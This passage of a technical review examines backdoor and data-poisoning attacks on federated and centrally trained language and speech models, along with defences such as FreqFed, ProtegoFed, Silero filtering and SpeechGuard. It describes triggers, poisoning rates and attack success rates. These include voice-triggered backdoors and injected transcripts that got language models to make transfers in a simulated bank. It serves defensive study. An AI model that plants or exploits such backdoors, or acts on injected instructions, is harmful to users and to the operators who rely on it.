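These methods fail when most clients hold poisoned data because they rely on most updates being clean. *FreqFed* (Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2023) assumes that attackers control fewer than half the clients, and it keeps the largest cluster of updates. If most clients hold the same kind of poison, that cluster carries the backdoor, and if all of them do, no choice between clients can remove it.

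### The conflicting results for FreqFed

The FedGraph tests conflict with FreqFed's success against a minority of malicious clients. Only four of the ten clients were malicious, yet FreqFed discarded honest updates more often than malicious ones. In the tests with LLaMA and a backdoor that made the model insult users, the attack success rate under FreqFed was 53% to 94%, depending on the trigger.

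*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a third test that helps narrow down the cause. In this simulation, 40% of the clients were malicious, and the honest ones had removed poisoned examples from their data before training.

| | Zhao, Hu and Liu | Chen and colleagues (FedGraph) | Zhao and colleagues (ProtegoFed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients with poison | A minority of 10, honest | 4 of 10, malicious | 40% of 25, malicious |
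| Distribution of data | Even | Uneven in text length | Even |
| Adapter rank | 4 | 32 | 4 |
| Rounds | 100 | 10 or 20 | 100 |
| Attack success rate with FreqFed | Near 0 | 53–94% | 0 |

(The main text of the FedGraph paper gives 20 rounds and its appendix gives 10.)

FreqFed coped with an equally large share of malicious clients in the ProtegoFed test, so neither their presence nor their share alone explains its failure against the FedGraph attacks. The distribution of data is the more likely cause. Honest clients with similar data form one large cluster, but if their data differ, they may split into smaller groups, and four malicious clients with nearly identical updates can then form the largest cluster. The results for one trigger, which combined three inserted words, fit this explanation well. FreqFed caught about 1% of the malicious updates and discarded 62% of the honest ones, which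 works out to nearly two thirds of the updates it kept being malicious.

Chen and colleagues also tested FedGraph on evenly distributed data, but they did not test FreqFed on it, so the explanation remains unconfirmed. Fereidooni and colleagues describe FreqFed as independent of how data are distributed.

Other differences may have contributed. Heavy poisoning and enlarged updates may have made the malicious clients in the FedGraph tests resemble each other more. The models may also have been damaged, since perplexity with FreqFed was about 459,000, even worse than without a defence. Updates from a healthy model may cluster differently.

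The teams may even have run different versions of FreqFed. Chen and colleagues describe it as transforming clients' weights, while Zhao, Hu and Liu describe a frequency analysis of gradient components. That choice can change the outcome, as it can with FLAME. Running one implementation on the same model with even and uneven data would resolve most of this uncertainty.

### How ProtegoFed finds poisoned examples

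ProtegoFed keeps every client in the federation and removes suspicious examples from each client's data. The idea is that poisoned examples teach the model to give the same output for many different inputs, so their gradients resemble each other and differ from those of clean examples.

An existing method, GraCeFul, finds poisoned examples this way when all the data are in one place, but it works less well on the small datasets of individual clients. When Zhao and colleagues divided the WebQA question set among ten clients, GraCeFul found only 47% to 79% of the poisoned examples, and the attack success rate was between 22% and 92%. ProtegoFed runs once, before the first training round, and lets clients help each other without exchanging text.

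1. Each client computes a separate gradient for every training example. It uses only one small matrix, the $B$ of an adapter in the last layer, which has 16,384 entries in a 7-billion-parameter model.
2. It applies a cosine transform to each gradient, reduces the result to two dimensions and clusters the examples. It tries two clustering methods and keeps the result with better-separated clusters. If neither separates them well, it treats all its data as clean.
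3. It averages the transformed gradients in its largest cluster, at their full length, and sends this average, called a centroid, to the server.
4. The server clusters the centroids, averages the largest group into a global centroid and sends that to all clients.
5. Each client adds the global centroid to its own data as one more point and repeats the clustering. It trains only on the examples in the cluster that contains the global centroid.

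The last two steps are meant for clients with so much poisoned data that it forms their largest cluster. In the most uneven test, clients found nearly all the poisoned examples with these steps and only about half without them.

The choice of $B$ matters. Using $A$ from the same layer cut the share of poisoned examples found from 100% to 37%. Zhao and colleagues put this down to the random starting values of $A$, but there is a simpler explanation. Apart from a constant factor, the gradients for loss $\mathcal L$ are

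$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial A}=B^\top\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial W},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial B}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial W}A^\top .$$

Before training, $B$ is zero, so the gradient for $A$ is zero for every example. As with Tao and colleagues' classifier, all clients must start from the same adapter, or their centroids will not be comparable.

The cosine transform may contribute nothing. As described in the paper, it keeps every frequency, so it is a rotation and leaves the distances and angles between gradients unchanged. The clusters should therefore be the same without it, apart from randomness in the algorithms. Anyone reimplementing the method would need to check whether the published code discards the high frequencies.

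### Results and the cost in clean data

The main tests used four sets of questions and 25 clients with evenly distributed data, 10% of which was poisoned. The triggers were rare words, a sentence, words spread over different parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style. ProtegoFed found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 16 combinations of question set and trigger. With FreqFed, the rate was above 90% in 13 of them, as expected when every client is affected.

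On FreebaseQA, GraCeFul also found every poisoned example and reduced the attack success rate to zero, so exchanging centroids isn't always necessary. Onion, a filter that removes surprising words, usually failed to remove the triggers but often deleted the key words of a question. On WebQA, its main-task accuracy fell from about 45% to below 10%.

ProtegoFed also reduced the attack success rate to zero on nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The share of clean data it discarded varied. For Llama-3.2-1B, the clients found 94.8% of the poisoned examples, with an F1 score of 68%. (F1 combines the share of poisoned examples found with the share of discarded examples that were poisoned.) These figures imply that nearly half the discarded examples were clean, and that the clients discarded about 9% of all the clean data. Main-task accuracy did not fall in that test. When none of the data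 were poisoned, ProtegoFed lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points.

Filtering added about 13 seconds, roughly 1% of the training time, but training on fewer examples saved more than that.

The paper's text and table differ in one case, the spread-out trigger on WebQA. Clients found 99.1% of the poisoned examples according to the text and 92% according to the table.

### What clients reveal to the server

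Averaging alone does not guarantee privacy. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the method is private because a client sends no text and its centroid does not correspond to any single example. However, the centroid is an average gradient, and the server can undo the cosine transform. *When the Aggregator Cheats* shows that a dishonest server can use shared updates to reconstruct samples resembling the clients' data.

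The server must see each client's centroid separately to cluster them. Under secure aggregation this is a new disclosure, although the later training updates can stay hidden. Without secure aggregation, the server already receives more information than this from every client in every round.

### Where ProtegoFed can fail

If most clients hold mainly poisoned data with the same trigger, the global centroid will probably represent the poisoned data. Clients would then keep the poisoned examples and delete the clean ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when poisoned data dominates on all clients. The method worked when 60% of clients held data that was 70% poisoned, but these clients were split into two equal groups with different triggers and outputs, so the remaining 40%, whose data were mostly clean, could still form the largest group.

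The uneven tests mainly varied how much data and how much poison each client had, so they do not show what happens when clients hold different kinds of clean data. If one hospital joined a federation of law firms, the server might exclude the hospital's centroid, and the global centroid could then lead the hospital to discard clean medical text.

All the main attacks also taught the model to add the same sentence to its answers, which makes poisoned gradients unusually alike. When Zhao and colleagues gave one trigger four different outputs, clients found only 62% of the poisoned examples. That attack succeeded less than 1% of the time even without a defence, so it was too weak to matter. Backdoors that produce varied but similar outputs, such as insults or biased answers, would be a harder test.

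Most of these datasets had 5,000 training examples, about 500 of them poisoned. A filter that finds 99% of poisoned examples misses five out of 500, but 500 out of 50,000. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found, the same detection rate gives less protection on a larger dataset.

Removing the backdoor after training is possible in principle. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, clients gradually weakened a backdoor with a semantic trigger by fine-tuning the finished model on their own clean data. A client with poisoned data would have to clean it first, or fine-tuning would restore the backdoor.

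Finally, ProtegoFed relies on clients to run it. Zhao and colleagues simulated malicious clients that skipped the filtering and sent the server centroids of their poisoned examples. Even when 40% of clients did this, the honest ones found 99.5% of the poison in their own data. But the malicious clients also sent backdoored updates, and the attack success rate rose to 40%. Adding FreqFed brought the rate back to zero. The combination requires access to individual updates, which rules out secure aggregation. Zhao and colleagues also tested it only with evenly distributed data, the condition under which FreqFed had already worked.

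## Federated defences tested on speaker verification and spoken commands

FreqFed gave conflicting results on language models with LoRA adapters, but it removed every backdoor in its developers' audio test. The model in that test was an LSTM that checked who was speaking, although the paper's abstract calls the task speech recognition. The test is therefore weak evidence that FreqFed would work on Transformers that transcribe speech.

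### Three tasks that papers call speech recognition

Speaker verification checks whether a speaker is who they claim to be. The model turns a recording into a vector, and the system compares it with one stored when the claimed person enrolled. Speaker identification, a related task, picks the speaker from a group. Spoken-command classification assigns a short clip to one of a fixed list of words. Speech recognition in the strict sense turns speech into text of any length.

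| Task | Output | What a backdoor might do | Usual measure of main-task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker verification | Accept or reject | Let a stranger pass as an enrolled user | Equal error rate, or accuracy |
| Spoken-command classification | One label, such as "stop" | Replace the command with another | Accuracy |
| Speech recognition | A transcript | Change, add or remove words | Word error rate |

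(The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects enrolled users.)

Papers often describe speaker verification and spoken-command tasks as speech recognition. *SpeechGuard* (2026) lists an attack on speaker verification among attacks on speech recognition, and Mai's *Federated Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition* (2024) studied spoken commands. Anyone looking for evidence about a speech recogniser should check what the tested model outputs, not just the paper's title.

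### How FreqFed works

FreqFed compares clients after applying a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of waves. JPEG compression uses the same transform on images. For a weight matrix with entries $x(m,n)$, $M$ rows and $N$ columns, the coefficients are

$$X(k,l)=c_k\,c_l\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(m,n)\cos\frac{k\pi(2m+1)}{2M}\cos\frac{l\pi(2n+1)}{2N}$$

where $c_k$ and $c_l$ are scaling factors. Small values of $k$ and $l$ are low frequencies, which describe gradual changes across the matrix. Large values describe changes from one entry to the next.

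In each round, the server in Fereidooni and colleagues' algorithm does the following.

1. It transforms the weights of every client's model.
2. It keeps only the low frequencies. For a square matrix with $s$ rows, these are the coefficients with $k+l\le s/2$, about an eighth of the total.
3. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients from these coefficients.
4. It groups the clients with HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that FLAME also uses.
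5. It averages the models in the largest cluster with equal weights and discards the rest.

A new implementation needs care with three details. The algorithm starts from one square matrix, but Fereidooni and colleagues don't explain how to arrange a network's many weight matrices into one. Their published scaling factors make some of the lowest-frequency coefficients about 500 times too small in a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, so the standard factors are safer. HDBSCAN usually gives all outliers the same label, so code that picks the most common label could average the outliers.

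Fereidooni and colleagues give two reasons for keeping low frequencies. The first is that most of the energy in a network's weights lies there. One of the papers they cite for this is about convolutional networks, where neighbouring weights in a filter act on neighbouring pixels, so a gradual change across the filter has a clear meaning. The second reason is that networks learn low frequencies first. That finding concerns how quickly a network's output varies as the input changes, not how its weights vary from one row of a matrix to the next.

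### Results on audio and text

The audio test used TIMIT, a collection of recordings in which 630 people each read ten sentences. Each speaker was one client. The model was an LSTM with about 12 million parameters, and the triggers were quiet tones. In one set of runs the attacker only poisoned data, and in the other, malicious clients also manipulated their models.

| Attack | Share poisoned or malicious | Attack success rate, no defence | Attack success rate, FreqFed | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, FreqFed |
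|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | 20% of data | 82.2% | 0% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| | 30% of data | 86.5% | 0% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| | 49% of data | 84.7% | 0% | 96.2% | 95.3% |
| Manipulated models | 20% of clients | 99.7% | 0% | 96.1% | 94.9% |
| | 30% of clients | 100% | 0% | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| | 49% of clients | 100% | 0% | 96.1% | 94.9% |

Accuracy fell by at most 1.2 percentage points, and it was always higher than in the attacked model without a defence. But Fereidooni and colleagues tested no other defence on TIMIT, so a simpler filter might have done just as well.

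They acknowledge that the trigger lies in the low frequencies of the audio, which they say makes it easier to detect in the low frequencies of the weights. The link between the two is not obvious. The model's input is 40 frequency bands in order of pitch, so neighbouring columns of the first weight matrix correspond to neighbouring pitches. But if a tone affects only one or two columns, the change spreads over all the frequencies of the transform, whether the tone is high or low.

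The text test used Reddit posts and an LSTM with about 20 million parameters. A quarter of the clients were malicious and trained the model to predict a chosen word after a trigger sentence such as "pasta from Astoria tastes". FreqFed cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0% and left main-task accuracy at 22.6%. It did the same against Neurotoxin, where accuracy stayed at 19.8%. However, the median, FLAME and three other defences also reduced the first attack to 0%, with accuracy between 22.1% and 22.6%, so the Reddit test gives little reason to prefer FreqFed.

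FreqFed's advantage was clearer across different kinds of data. Of the ten defences compared, only FreqFed, FLAME, FoolsGold (which gives less weight to clients that resemble each other) and DeepSight stopped the backdoor on Reddit, CIFAR-10 and device traffic. FreqFed had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 86.5%, compared with 85.6% for FLAME.

Uneven data may not explain FreqFed's failure on language models. In another image test, each client's images came from a single class, and up to 49% of the clients were malicious and submitted nearly identical models, but FreqFed still reduced the attack success rate to zero. Uneven data could still be the cause if they matter more for LoRA adapters than for a small image network.

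### Do low frequencies mean anything in a Transformer?

The order of hidden units in a feed-forward layer is arbitrary, because the layer's output is a sum over its units. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) states the general rule as

$$f(x_0,\theta^{S(P)})=f(x_0,\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\theta^{S(P)}$ for the same weights with the hidden units reordered consistently in every layer. BERT-base has 3,072 such units per feed-forward layer. Attention heads can also change places without affecting the output.

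Reordering weights can greatly change how their energy is spread across frequencies. In a column of four weights, (1, 1, −1, −1), about 85% of the energy lies at the lowest frequency above zero. Swapping the two middle weights gives (1, −1, 1, −1), which has the same share at the highest frequency. If each weight belongs to a different hidden unit, and the server also swaps the two middle units' other parameters, the model's behaviour doesn't change.

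The server can still compare clients as long as they all keep their units in the same order. *Fed2* (2021) argues that matching clients' weights by position can be misleading because units may end up in different places. The risk seems small when clients fine-tune the same global model. In *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023), the units of image networks almost never changed order late in training, although those of a ResNet-18 changed order many times while the learning rate was high. Order is a bigger problem for detectors that compare models trained from different random starting points. On such models, one detector in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) did little better than guessing until its developers sorted the weights by size.

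The harder question is why low frequencies should reveal more than any others. Research on Transformer weights gives little support for this:

- *LoCA* (2025) describes fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on 52,000 instructions. A statistical test could not distinguish the changes in the weights from a Gaussian distribution. If the changes are also independent of each other, which this test does not establish, every frequency has the same energy on average.
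- *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) maps the most important weights in a Transformer with one-bit weights. In the feed-forward matrices, the rows and columns that contained them were scattered over the whole matrix. In attention, they were concentrated in a few heads. Even there, a block of weights with irregular signs spreads over all frequencies.
- *MaCP* (2024), a fine-tuning method based on the cosine transform, selects coefficients from low, middle and high frequencies.
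- *HeuFouFT* (2026) concludes that a spectrum alone cannot show which frequencies are most useful for fine-tuning. The best range varied with the measure of performance.
- *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) uses the cosine transform to compress what machines send each other during training. It keeps the largest coefficients, whatever their frequency. The transform compresses best when neighbouring entries are strongly correlated.

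None of these studies is about backdoors. In the closest test, Fereidooni and colleagues simulated malicious clients that repeatedly restored the low frequencies to ordinary values during training. The backdoor then failed even without a defence. This does not establish that the backdoor needs low frequencies, because they did not try the same with an equal number of other coefficients, and constantly overwriting any large part of the weights could prevent a model from learning a backdoor. The procedure also disrupted ordinary learning, as main-task accuracy without a defence fell from 96.8% to 83.9% in the test on handwritten digits. Both tests used image networks.

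FreqFed could still work on a Transformer even if low frequencies have no special meaning. LSTM units can be reordered in the same way, yet FreqFed worked on two LSTMs. If the differences between clients look like random noise, the coefficients FreqFed keeps are similar to a random sample, and their cosine distances approximate those for the whole model. FreqFed would then be much like the first stage of FLAME and would probably share its weaknesses, including sentence triggers that make a malicious update look ordinary.

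Keeping only an eighth of the coefficients would also make a small backdoor about 2.8 times harder to detect, by the calculation used earlier for distance-based filters. Under the same assumption of random noise, the sum of squared shifts falls by a factor of 8, but the random variation in the squared distance falls by a factor of only $\sqrt8$.

A defender can test with little computation whether FreqFed's results depend on the order of the hidden units. The defender applies the same random reordering to every client's model, runs FreqFed on the result, and repeats this with several other orders. Reordering doesn't change the models' behaviour, so any change in which clients FreqFed discards comes only from the order of the units. A second test replaces the low frequencies with a random eighth of the coefficients. If detection stays equally good, the choice of low frequencies adds nothing.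 No published study appears to have run either test on a Transformer.

### Attacks on federated speaker models

In *Sample-Independent Federated Learning Backdoor Attack in Speaker Recognition*, Xu, Xu and Zhang (2024) attacked SincNet and AudioNet, two convolutional networks that identify speakers. They used recordings from TIMIT, LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb2. Each round involved ten of 3,000 clients, usually including one malicious client.

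The attack success rate was 100% whenever the backdoor was active, and main-task accuracy stayed between 97.9% and 99.8%. Certain values inside the network activate this backdoor, which happened by chance for 0.13% to 0.85% of recordings. At a rate of 0.14%, a system that handles 10,000 recordings a day would give the attacker's answer about 14 times a day. Because the sound contains no trigger, a defender has nothing suspicious to filter out or reconstruct, although the attacker can't choose when the backdoor activates.

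Krum, Multi-Krum and the median all stopped the attack. Differential privacy, the trimmed mean and pruning (here, removing abnormally large parameter updates) only weakened it, and all three noticeably reduced main-task accuracy, differential privacy most of all. Xu, Xu and Zhang also list averaging weighted by dataset size as a defence that weakened the attack, although standard federated averaging already uses this weighting.

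These results suggest that comparing clients can work on speaker models, but they cover only one unusual attack. Xu, Xu and Zhang plot the results without giving attack success rates for each defence, and they do not state which network and dataset they used for the comparison. They also do not report the equal error rate, so a defender could not tell how the defences affect the balance between accepting strangers and rejecting enrolled users.

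Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) come closer to Transformers in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack Towards Federated Automatic Speaker Verification*, presented at the signal-processing conference ICASSP. They base their attack on a "personalized transformer", aim to make the backdoor last and evade anomaly detection when clients' data differ, and report that it outperforms earlier attacks. They also propose a defence that adapts each client's weight in the average, but make no claim in the abstract about how well it works. The task is again speaker verification, so even a strong result would not show whether the defence protects a model that produces transcripts.

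### Spoken commands

There is less evidence on spoken commands. In a master's thesis, Mai simulated 40 clients and 20 rounds of training on Speech Commands, a set of about 100,000 one-second recordings, mostly of single words. Without an attack, the model reached 85% accuracy.

When one client mislabelled all its recordings, accuracy fell from 79% to below 23% in the round that included that client. An attack that altered the pitch of the recordings had a much smaller effect, at most about two percentage points in the tests that added synthetic speech to the training data. Monitoring overall accuracy would therefore expose crude mislabelling but could easily miss a backdoor. The thesis does not report attack success rates, so it is unclear whether the model learned to respond to the altered pitch. Mai also did not test any server-side defence.

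### Speech recognisers

The closest study of a defended speech recogniser is *Federated Learning for ASR Based on FedEA* (2024). It uses wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech Transformer, and Aishell, 178 hours of professional recordings. The recogniser had an error rate of 10.84% without malicious clients. When many malicious clients contributed disruptive data, the FedEA method gave them less weight, and training still converged.

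This experiment tests defence against disruption rather than backdoors. The method's full name, Federated Error Average, suggests that it weights clients by error rate. If so, it would probably miss a malicious client whose model transcribes ordinary speech well and fails only when a trigger is present.

*SpeechGuard* describes a gap in backdoor defences for speech recognition and notes that defences developed for images and text still need testing on speech. The gap is wider for federated learning. Apple's study of a large speech Transformer included only honest clients, and a search of the literature up to December 2026 found no backdoor defence tested on a federated Transformer speech recogniser.

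## Protecting Transformer speech recognisers

All the backdoor tests below used central training, where one party holds the data and trains the whole model. They show which parts of a speech recogniser can carry a backdoor and which checks can find one. Averaging many clients' updates could make these backdoors weaker or more durable, so the success rates may be different in federated learning.

### How speech changes the problem

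Most speech recognisers first turn a recording into a spectrogram, a grid of the sound's energy in each frequency band at each moment, though some, such as WavLM, compute their own features from the waveform. An encoder then produces a vector for each short slice of sound, and usually a decoder writes the transcript one token at a time. In a speech language model, a small network called the connector converts the encoder's vectors into input for an ordinary language model, which writes the text.

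A trigger can be any sound that reaches the microphone, such as a car horn or a particular person's voice. *Hidden in the Noise* (2025) reports an average attack success rate of 88.7% for noise triggers in audio language models. Defences that check an embedding table row by row don't apply to sounds. The attacker's target output can also be a whole sentence that nobody said.

Honest clients also differ more from one another. In *Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs*, Luque, Sant and López (2026) trained speech language models with 316 simulated clients, each holding one person's audiobook recordings. The clients differed in voice, microphone, room and often language. 256 of them read in English and only one read in Polish. A filter that keeps the largest group of similar updates could easily discard the Polish reader's update.

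In a system that combined Whisper's encoder with the language model TinyLlama, the word error rate was 14.2% whether or not the clients trained the encoder. Luque and colleagues suspect that each client adapted the encoder to its own speaker and that these changes cancelled out in the average, though they give no measurements of the updates. If so, a backdoor in the encoder would have a low relative strength and be hard to screen out. A few malicious clients that all changed the encoder in the same direction could also account for much of the average. Training the encoder at a low learning rate did help with another language model, EuroLLM, so any cancellation was not universal.

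The clients sent LoRA adapters for the encoder and the language model, plus all the connector's weights. By our calculation, the connector holds more than half of the trained parameters in the TinyLlama system, so it may dominate any distance measured over the whole update. The server should compare the three parts separately, and per-layer clipping should give each part its own limits.

Clients may train different layers. In *Adaptive Federated Fine-Tuning of Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2026), half the clients trained only the shallow layers, to simulate less powerful devices. The server could compare the deeper layers only among the other half, where malicious clients could more easily form a majority.

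### Environmental sounds and Whisper

In 2024, most research on audio backdoors concerned spoken commands. In *Hidden in Plain Sound*, Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024) instead attacked Whisper Tiny, a speech recogniser with 39 million parameters, while training it on instructions for a robotic vehicle. Seven people recorded 100 phrases each, and copies with added background noise brought the training set to 1,700 recordings. In the paper's scenario, the victim downloads a dataset poisoned by someone else, as an affected client might.

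The triggers were the sounds of a finger snap, a car horn, a hydraulic lift, and a forklift's reversing alarm sounding two or three times. Each made Whisper add a phrase to the transcript, such as "reboot" or "move forward and stop". With 5% of the recordings poisoned, the attack success rate was about 90% for every trigger placed before or after speech. Longer phrases worked about as well as short ones. The hydraulic lift sound played on its own succeeded only about 60% of the time, perhaps because it resembled the industrial noise in the training set. The word error rate on ordinary recordings changed by less than half a percentage point.

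As a defence, Bartolini and colleagues used Silero, a small model that detects speech:

1. Lower the volume of the recording, which makes Silero less likely to mistake other sounds for speech.
2. Cut the recording into chunks of 32 or 64 milliseconds.
3. Let Silero estimate how likely each chunk is to contain speech, and discard those below a threshold.
4. Join the remaining chunks, restore the volume and pass the result to Whisper.

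This almost eliminated the finger-snap and hydraulic-lift backdoors at every threshold. The car horn and the forklift alarm were harder to remove when they followed speech or when people were talking in the background. In the worst case, a car horn after speech, the attack success rate fell only from about 90% to 60%. Silero's score for each chunk depends partly on earlier chunks, so a long sentence may make the sound that follows it look like speech.

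The filter also removes some real speech. At the recommended settings (a threshold of 0.7, half the volume and short chunks), the word error rate rose from 1% to 4%, and the most aggressive filtering raised it to 9.5%. The test recordings came from the same seven people reading the same phrases as in training, so the increase in errors could be different for unrestricted speech.

A client device can run this filter before each transcription, since filtering and transcribing together took much less time than the recording lasted. Using it to clean training data is riskier because it would remove the car horn but leave "shut down" in the transcript, which could teach the model to add the phrase to ordinary speech. A client could instead set aside recordings whose transcripts differ greatly from what the starting model produces. This is untested, and it would exclude speakers whom the starting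 model transcribes badly, who need the training most.

### Which component carries the backdoor

Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, poisoned the parts of a speech language model separately. They first attacked complete systems with four encoders: WavLM, HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper. The trigger was a typewriter click, and the target was the transcript "This is a malicious sentence." The attack success rate was 91% to 99%, but only when the click recurred throughout the recording. A single click was enough to change the model's answer about the speaker's emotion, age or gender.

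They then used WavLM to compare the components. The table gives attack success rates in percent. "Poisoned" means the component was learning from poisoned data.

| Encoder | Connector | Language model | Transcription | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Poisoned | Poisoned | 99.2 | 93.7 |
| Clean, frozen | Poisoned | Poisoned | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| Poisoned | Clean, frozen | Clean, frozen | 95.9 | 90.1 |
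| Clean, frozen | Poisoned | Clean, frozen | 59.0 | 85.3 |
| Clean, frozen | Clean, frozen | Poisoned | 0.0 | 57.1 |
| Poisoned earlier, now frozen | Retrained on clean data | Retrained on clean data | 0.0 | 63.5 |

Freezing a clean encoder is not enough, because the connector and the language model can still learn the backdoor. Freezing both the encoder and the connector stopped the transcription backdoor. A federation could do the same by letting clients train only the language model's adapter. However, the connector often starts with random weights, as it did in three of the four systems that Luque and colleagues tested, so someone would first have to train it on trusted speech.

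The last row matters for a federation that starts from a public encoder. When Fortier and colleagues reused a poisoned encoder and retrained the other parts on clean data, the transcription backdoor disappeared. The encoder still produced clearly different vectors for recordings with and without clicks, but the retrained connector made them almost identical. For emotion, the connector removed only part of the difference. Fortier and colleagues suggest this is because a false emotion is often plausible, whereas a false transcript contradicts the clean training data.

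A backdoor designed for the encoder can survive this kind of retraining. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) trained HuBERT and WavLM to produce nearly the same vector for any speech that contained a siren or another everyday sound. A connector can't recover words that the encoder has discarded, so the attacker can make the transcript useless but can't choose what it says.

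Yun and colleagues fine-tuned the HuBERT encoder for speech recognition and measured word error rates:

| Input | Clean encoder | Backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, digital file | 11.2% | 11.5% |
| Speech and siren, digital file | 13.8% | 99.9% |
| Speech and siren from two loudspeakers | 24.8% | 82.7% |

In the loudspeaker test, the siren and the room alone caused an error rate of 25%, so a defender should always run the same recordings through a clean model for comparison. Yun and colleagues found that extensive fine-tuning of the whole model can weaken the backdoor, but this takes substantial resources and must be done separately for each task.

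Before the first round, a server could mix common sounds into public speech and check whether the encoder gives unrelated sentences nearly identical vectors. This check resembles what *Patronus* does for text and requires no client audio. It can miss triggers that combine sounds. When Yun and colleagues used a beep followed by a bark as the trigger, the word error rate was 82%, but it stayed below 15% for either sound alone or the reverse order.

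Searching the training data for poisoned recordings was also difficult. Fortier and colleagues tried activation clustering, which divides the examples of a target class into two groups by their activation vectors, on the assumption that one group will contain the poison. Instead, the groups mostly separated men from women. Dividing the examples into four groups did isolate the poisoned recordings, but they found that number by trial and error. On a phone with only one user's voice, gender would not interfere, though there might be too few recordings to cluster.

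### When a person's voice is the trigger

A filter that removes odd sounds cannot remove a trigger that is the speaker's own voice. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues demonstrated such a trigger in *You Are the Trigger* (October 2026). They trained speech models to write "I am hacked" whenever the actress Judi Dench spoke, whatever she said, and to transcribe other people normally. Two minutes of her real speech, supplemented with synthetic speech in her voice, were enough.

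The table gives the results on new recordings. The last column shows how the word error rate changed on FLEURS, a speech dataset the attackers had not trained on.

| Model | Attack success rate | False activations by other speakers | Word error rate on FLEURS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 6.7% → 13.2% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0% | 9.2% → 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 5.9% → 30.9% |
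| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 9.9% → 26.3% |

Four other voices gave average success rates of 50% to 68% on Whisper-medium. False activations were more common among similar voices, reaching 11% for the people who sounded most like Naomi Watts.

A server can test each new global model on public speech that clients are unlikely to have used. This would probably have exposed the Qwen backdoors, since the two models output the false sentence for 26% and 19% of the FLEURS recordings. It would be less useful for Parakeet, whose word error rate barely changed.

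Voice-activity filtering doesn't remove the trigger because it keeps the part of the recording that contains it. Checking the words can't find the trigger either, since the target can be any text. Ordinary distortion doesn't reliably remove it. On Whisper-medium, the attack success rate was still 81% with added noise and 84% with room echo. Limiting the sound to telephone frequencies reduced the rate to 53% on average, but the result varied widely between the three training runs.

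An alternative is to disguise the speaker's voice. Krčo and colleagues tried one method that shifts the voice's characteristic frequencies and another that generates the same words in a different voice. For two target speakers on Whisper-medium, the first method cut the attack success rate to 7% and 3%, and the second cut it to almost zero. But when the attacker included disguised recordings in training, the rate was between 53% and 99%. Such a model may have learned to recognise the disguise instead of the speaker. A defender could check this by testing whether other people's disguised voices also trigger the backdoor.

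Further training on clean speech worked better on Whisper. It reduced attack success rates of 55% and 66% to at most 2.3%, even without recordings of the target. On Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, training on recordings of European Parliament speeches left attack success rates of 19% and 46%. Rounds of federated training by honest clients might likewise remove such a backdoor from an initial Whisper model, unless a malicious client kept renewing it.

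A server that inspects the encoder only for unusually strong speaker information may detect some backdoors but could miss others. Krčo and colleagues trained a model in two stages. The first made it pay more attention to who was speaking, and the second attached the false transcript to one person, the target. The target's identity then dominated the vectors of the late encoder layers. Copying one of those layers into a model that had skipped the first stage activated the backdoor on 12 of 16 recordings that had previously failed to trigger it. But the one-stage model already had a backdoor of its own, with an average attack success rate of 85%, and its encoder showed no such dominance.

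Clients have an advantage in detecting this backdoor because the trigger may be the voice of one of their users. Before accepting a new global model, a device could run it on a few stored recordings of its user and compare the transcripts with the correct text. No study has tested this check. It would easily catch the transcript "I am hacked", but Krčo and colleagues also trained Whisper to add or remove the word "not", which worked on 35% of suitable recordings. Adding "not" to a 20-word sentence raises its word error rate by only five percentage points, so the device should check for changed negations as well as total errors.

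An altered transcript can also cause a language model to act on a false instruction. In another test, 93% of the target's transcripts included an instruction, added by Whisper, to transfer $5,000. When a sample of these transcripts was given to language models, 48% to 82% led to a transfer in a simulated bank, depending on the model. An app can limit this risk by asking the user to confirm such actions.

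### How SpeechGuard detects and removes a trigger

SpeechGuard checks recordings while the model is in use. The paper dates from a 2024 conference, although the manuscript appeared online only in 2026. Its first stage relies on the fact that a strong trigger often still works when other sounds are mixed in:

1. Mix the recording with other clean recordings at a tenth of its power.
2. Run the $N$ mixtures through the model and calculate their average entropy, where $y_{n,i}$ is the probability of class $i$ for mixture $n$:

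$$H=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

3. Flag the recording if $H$ is unusually low, meaning that the model remains confident despite the added sound. The threshold comes from 1,000 clean recordings and a chosen false-alarm rate.

*SpeechGuard* tested this on spoken commands and spoken digits. The triggers were random noise, an environmental sound and a 6 kHz tone, which the paper calls ultrasonic although it is audible. The ranges below cover the three triggers.

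| Model and data | Missed triggers at 1% false alarms | Missed triggers at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, commands | 0–1.5% | 0–0.8% |
| LSTM with attention, commands | 2.9–16.1% | 2.6–6.5% |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0–1.5% | 0–0.1% |
| LSTM with attention, digits | 5.9–11.4% | 5.6–10.0% |

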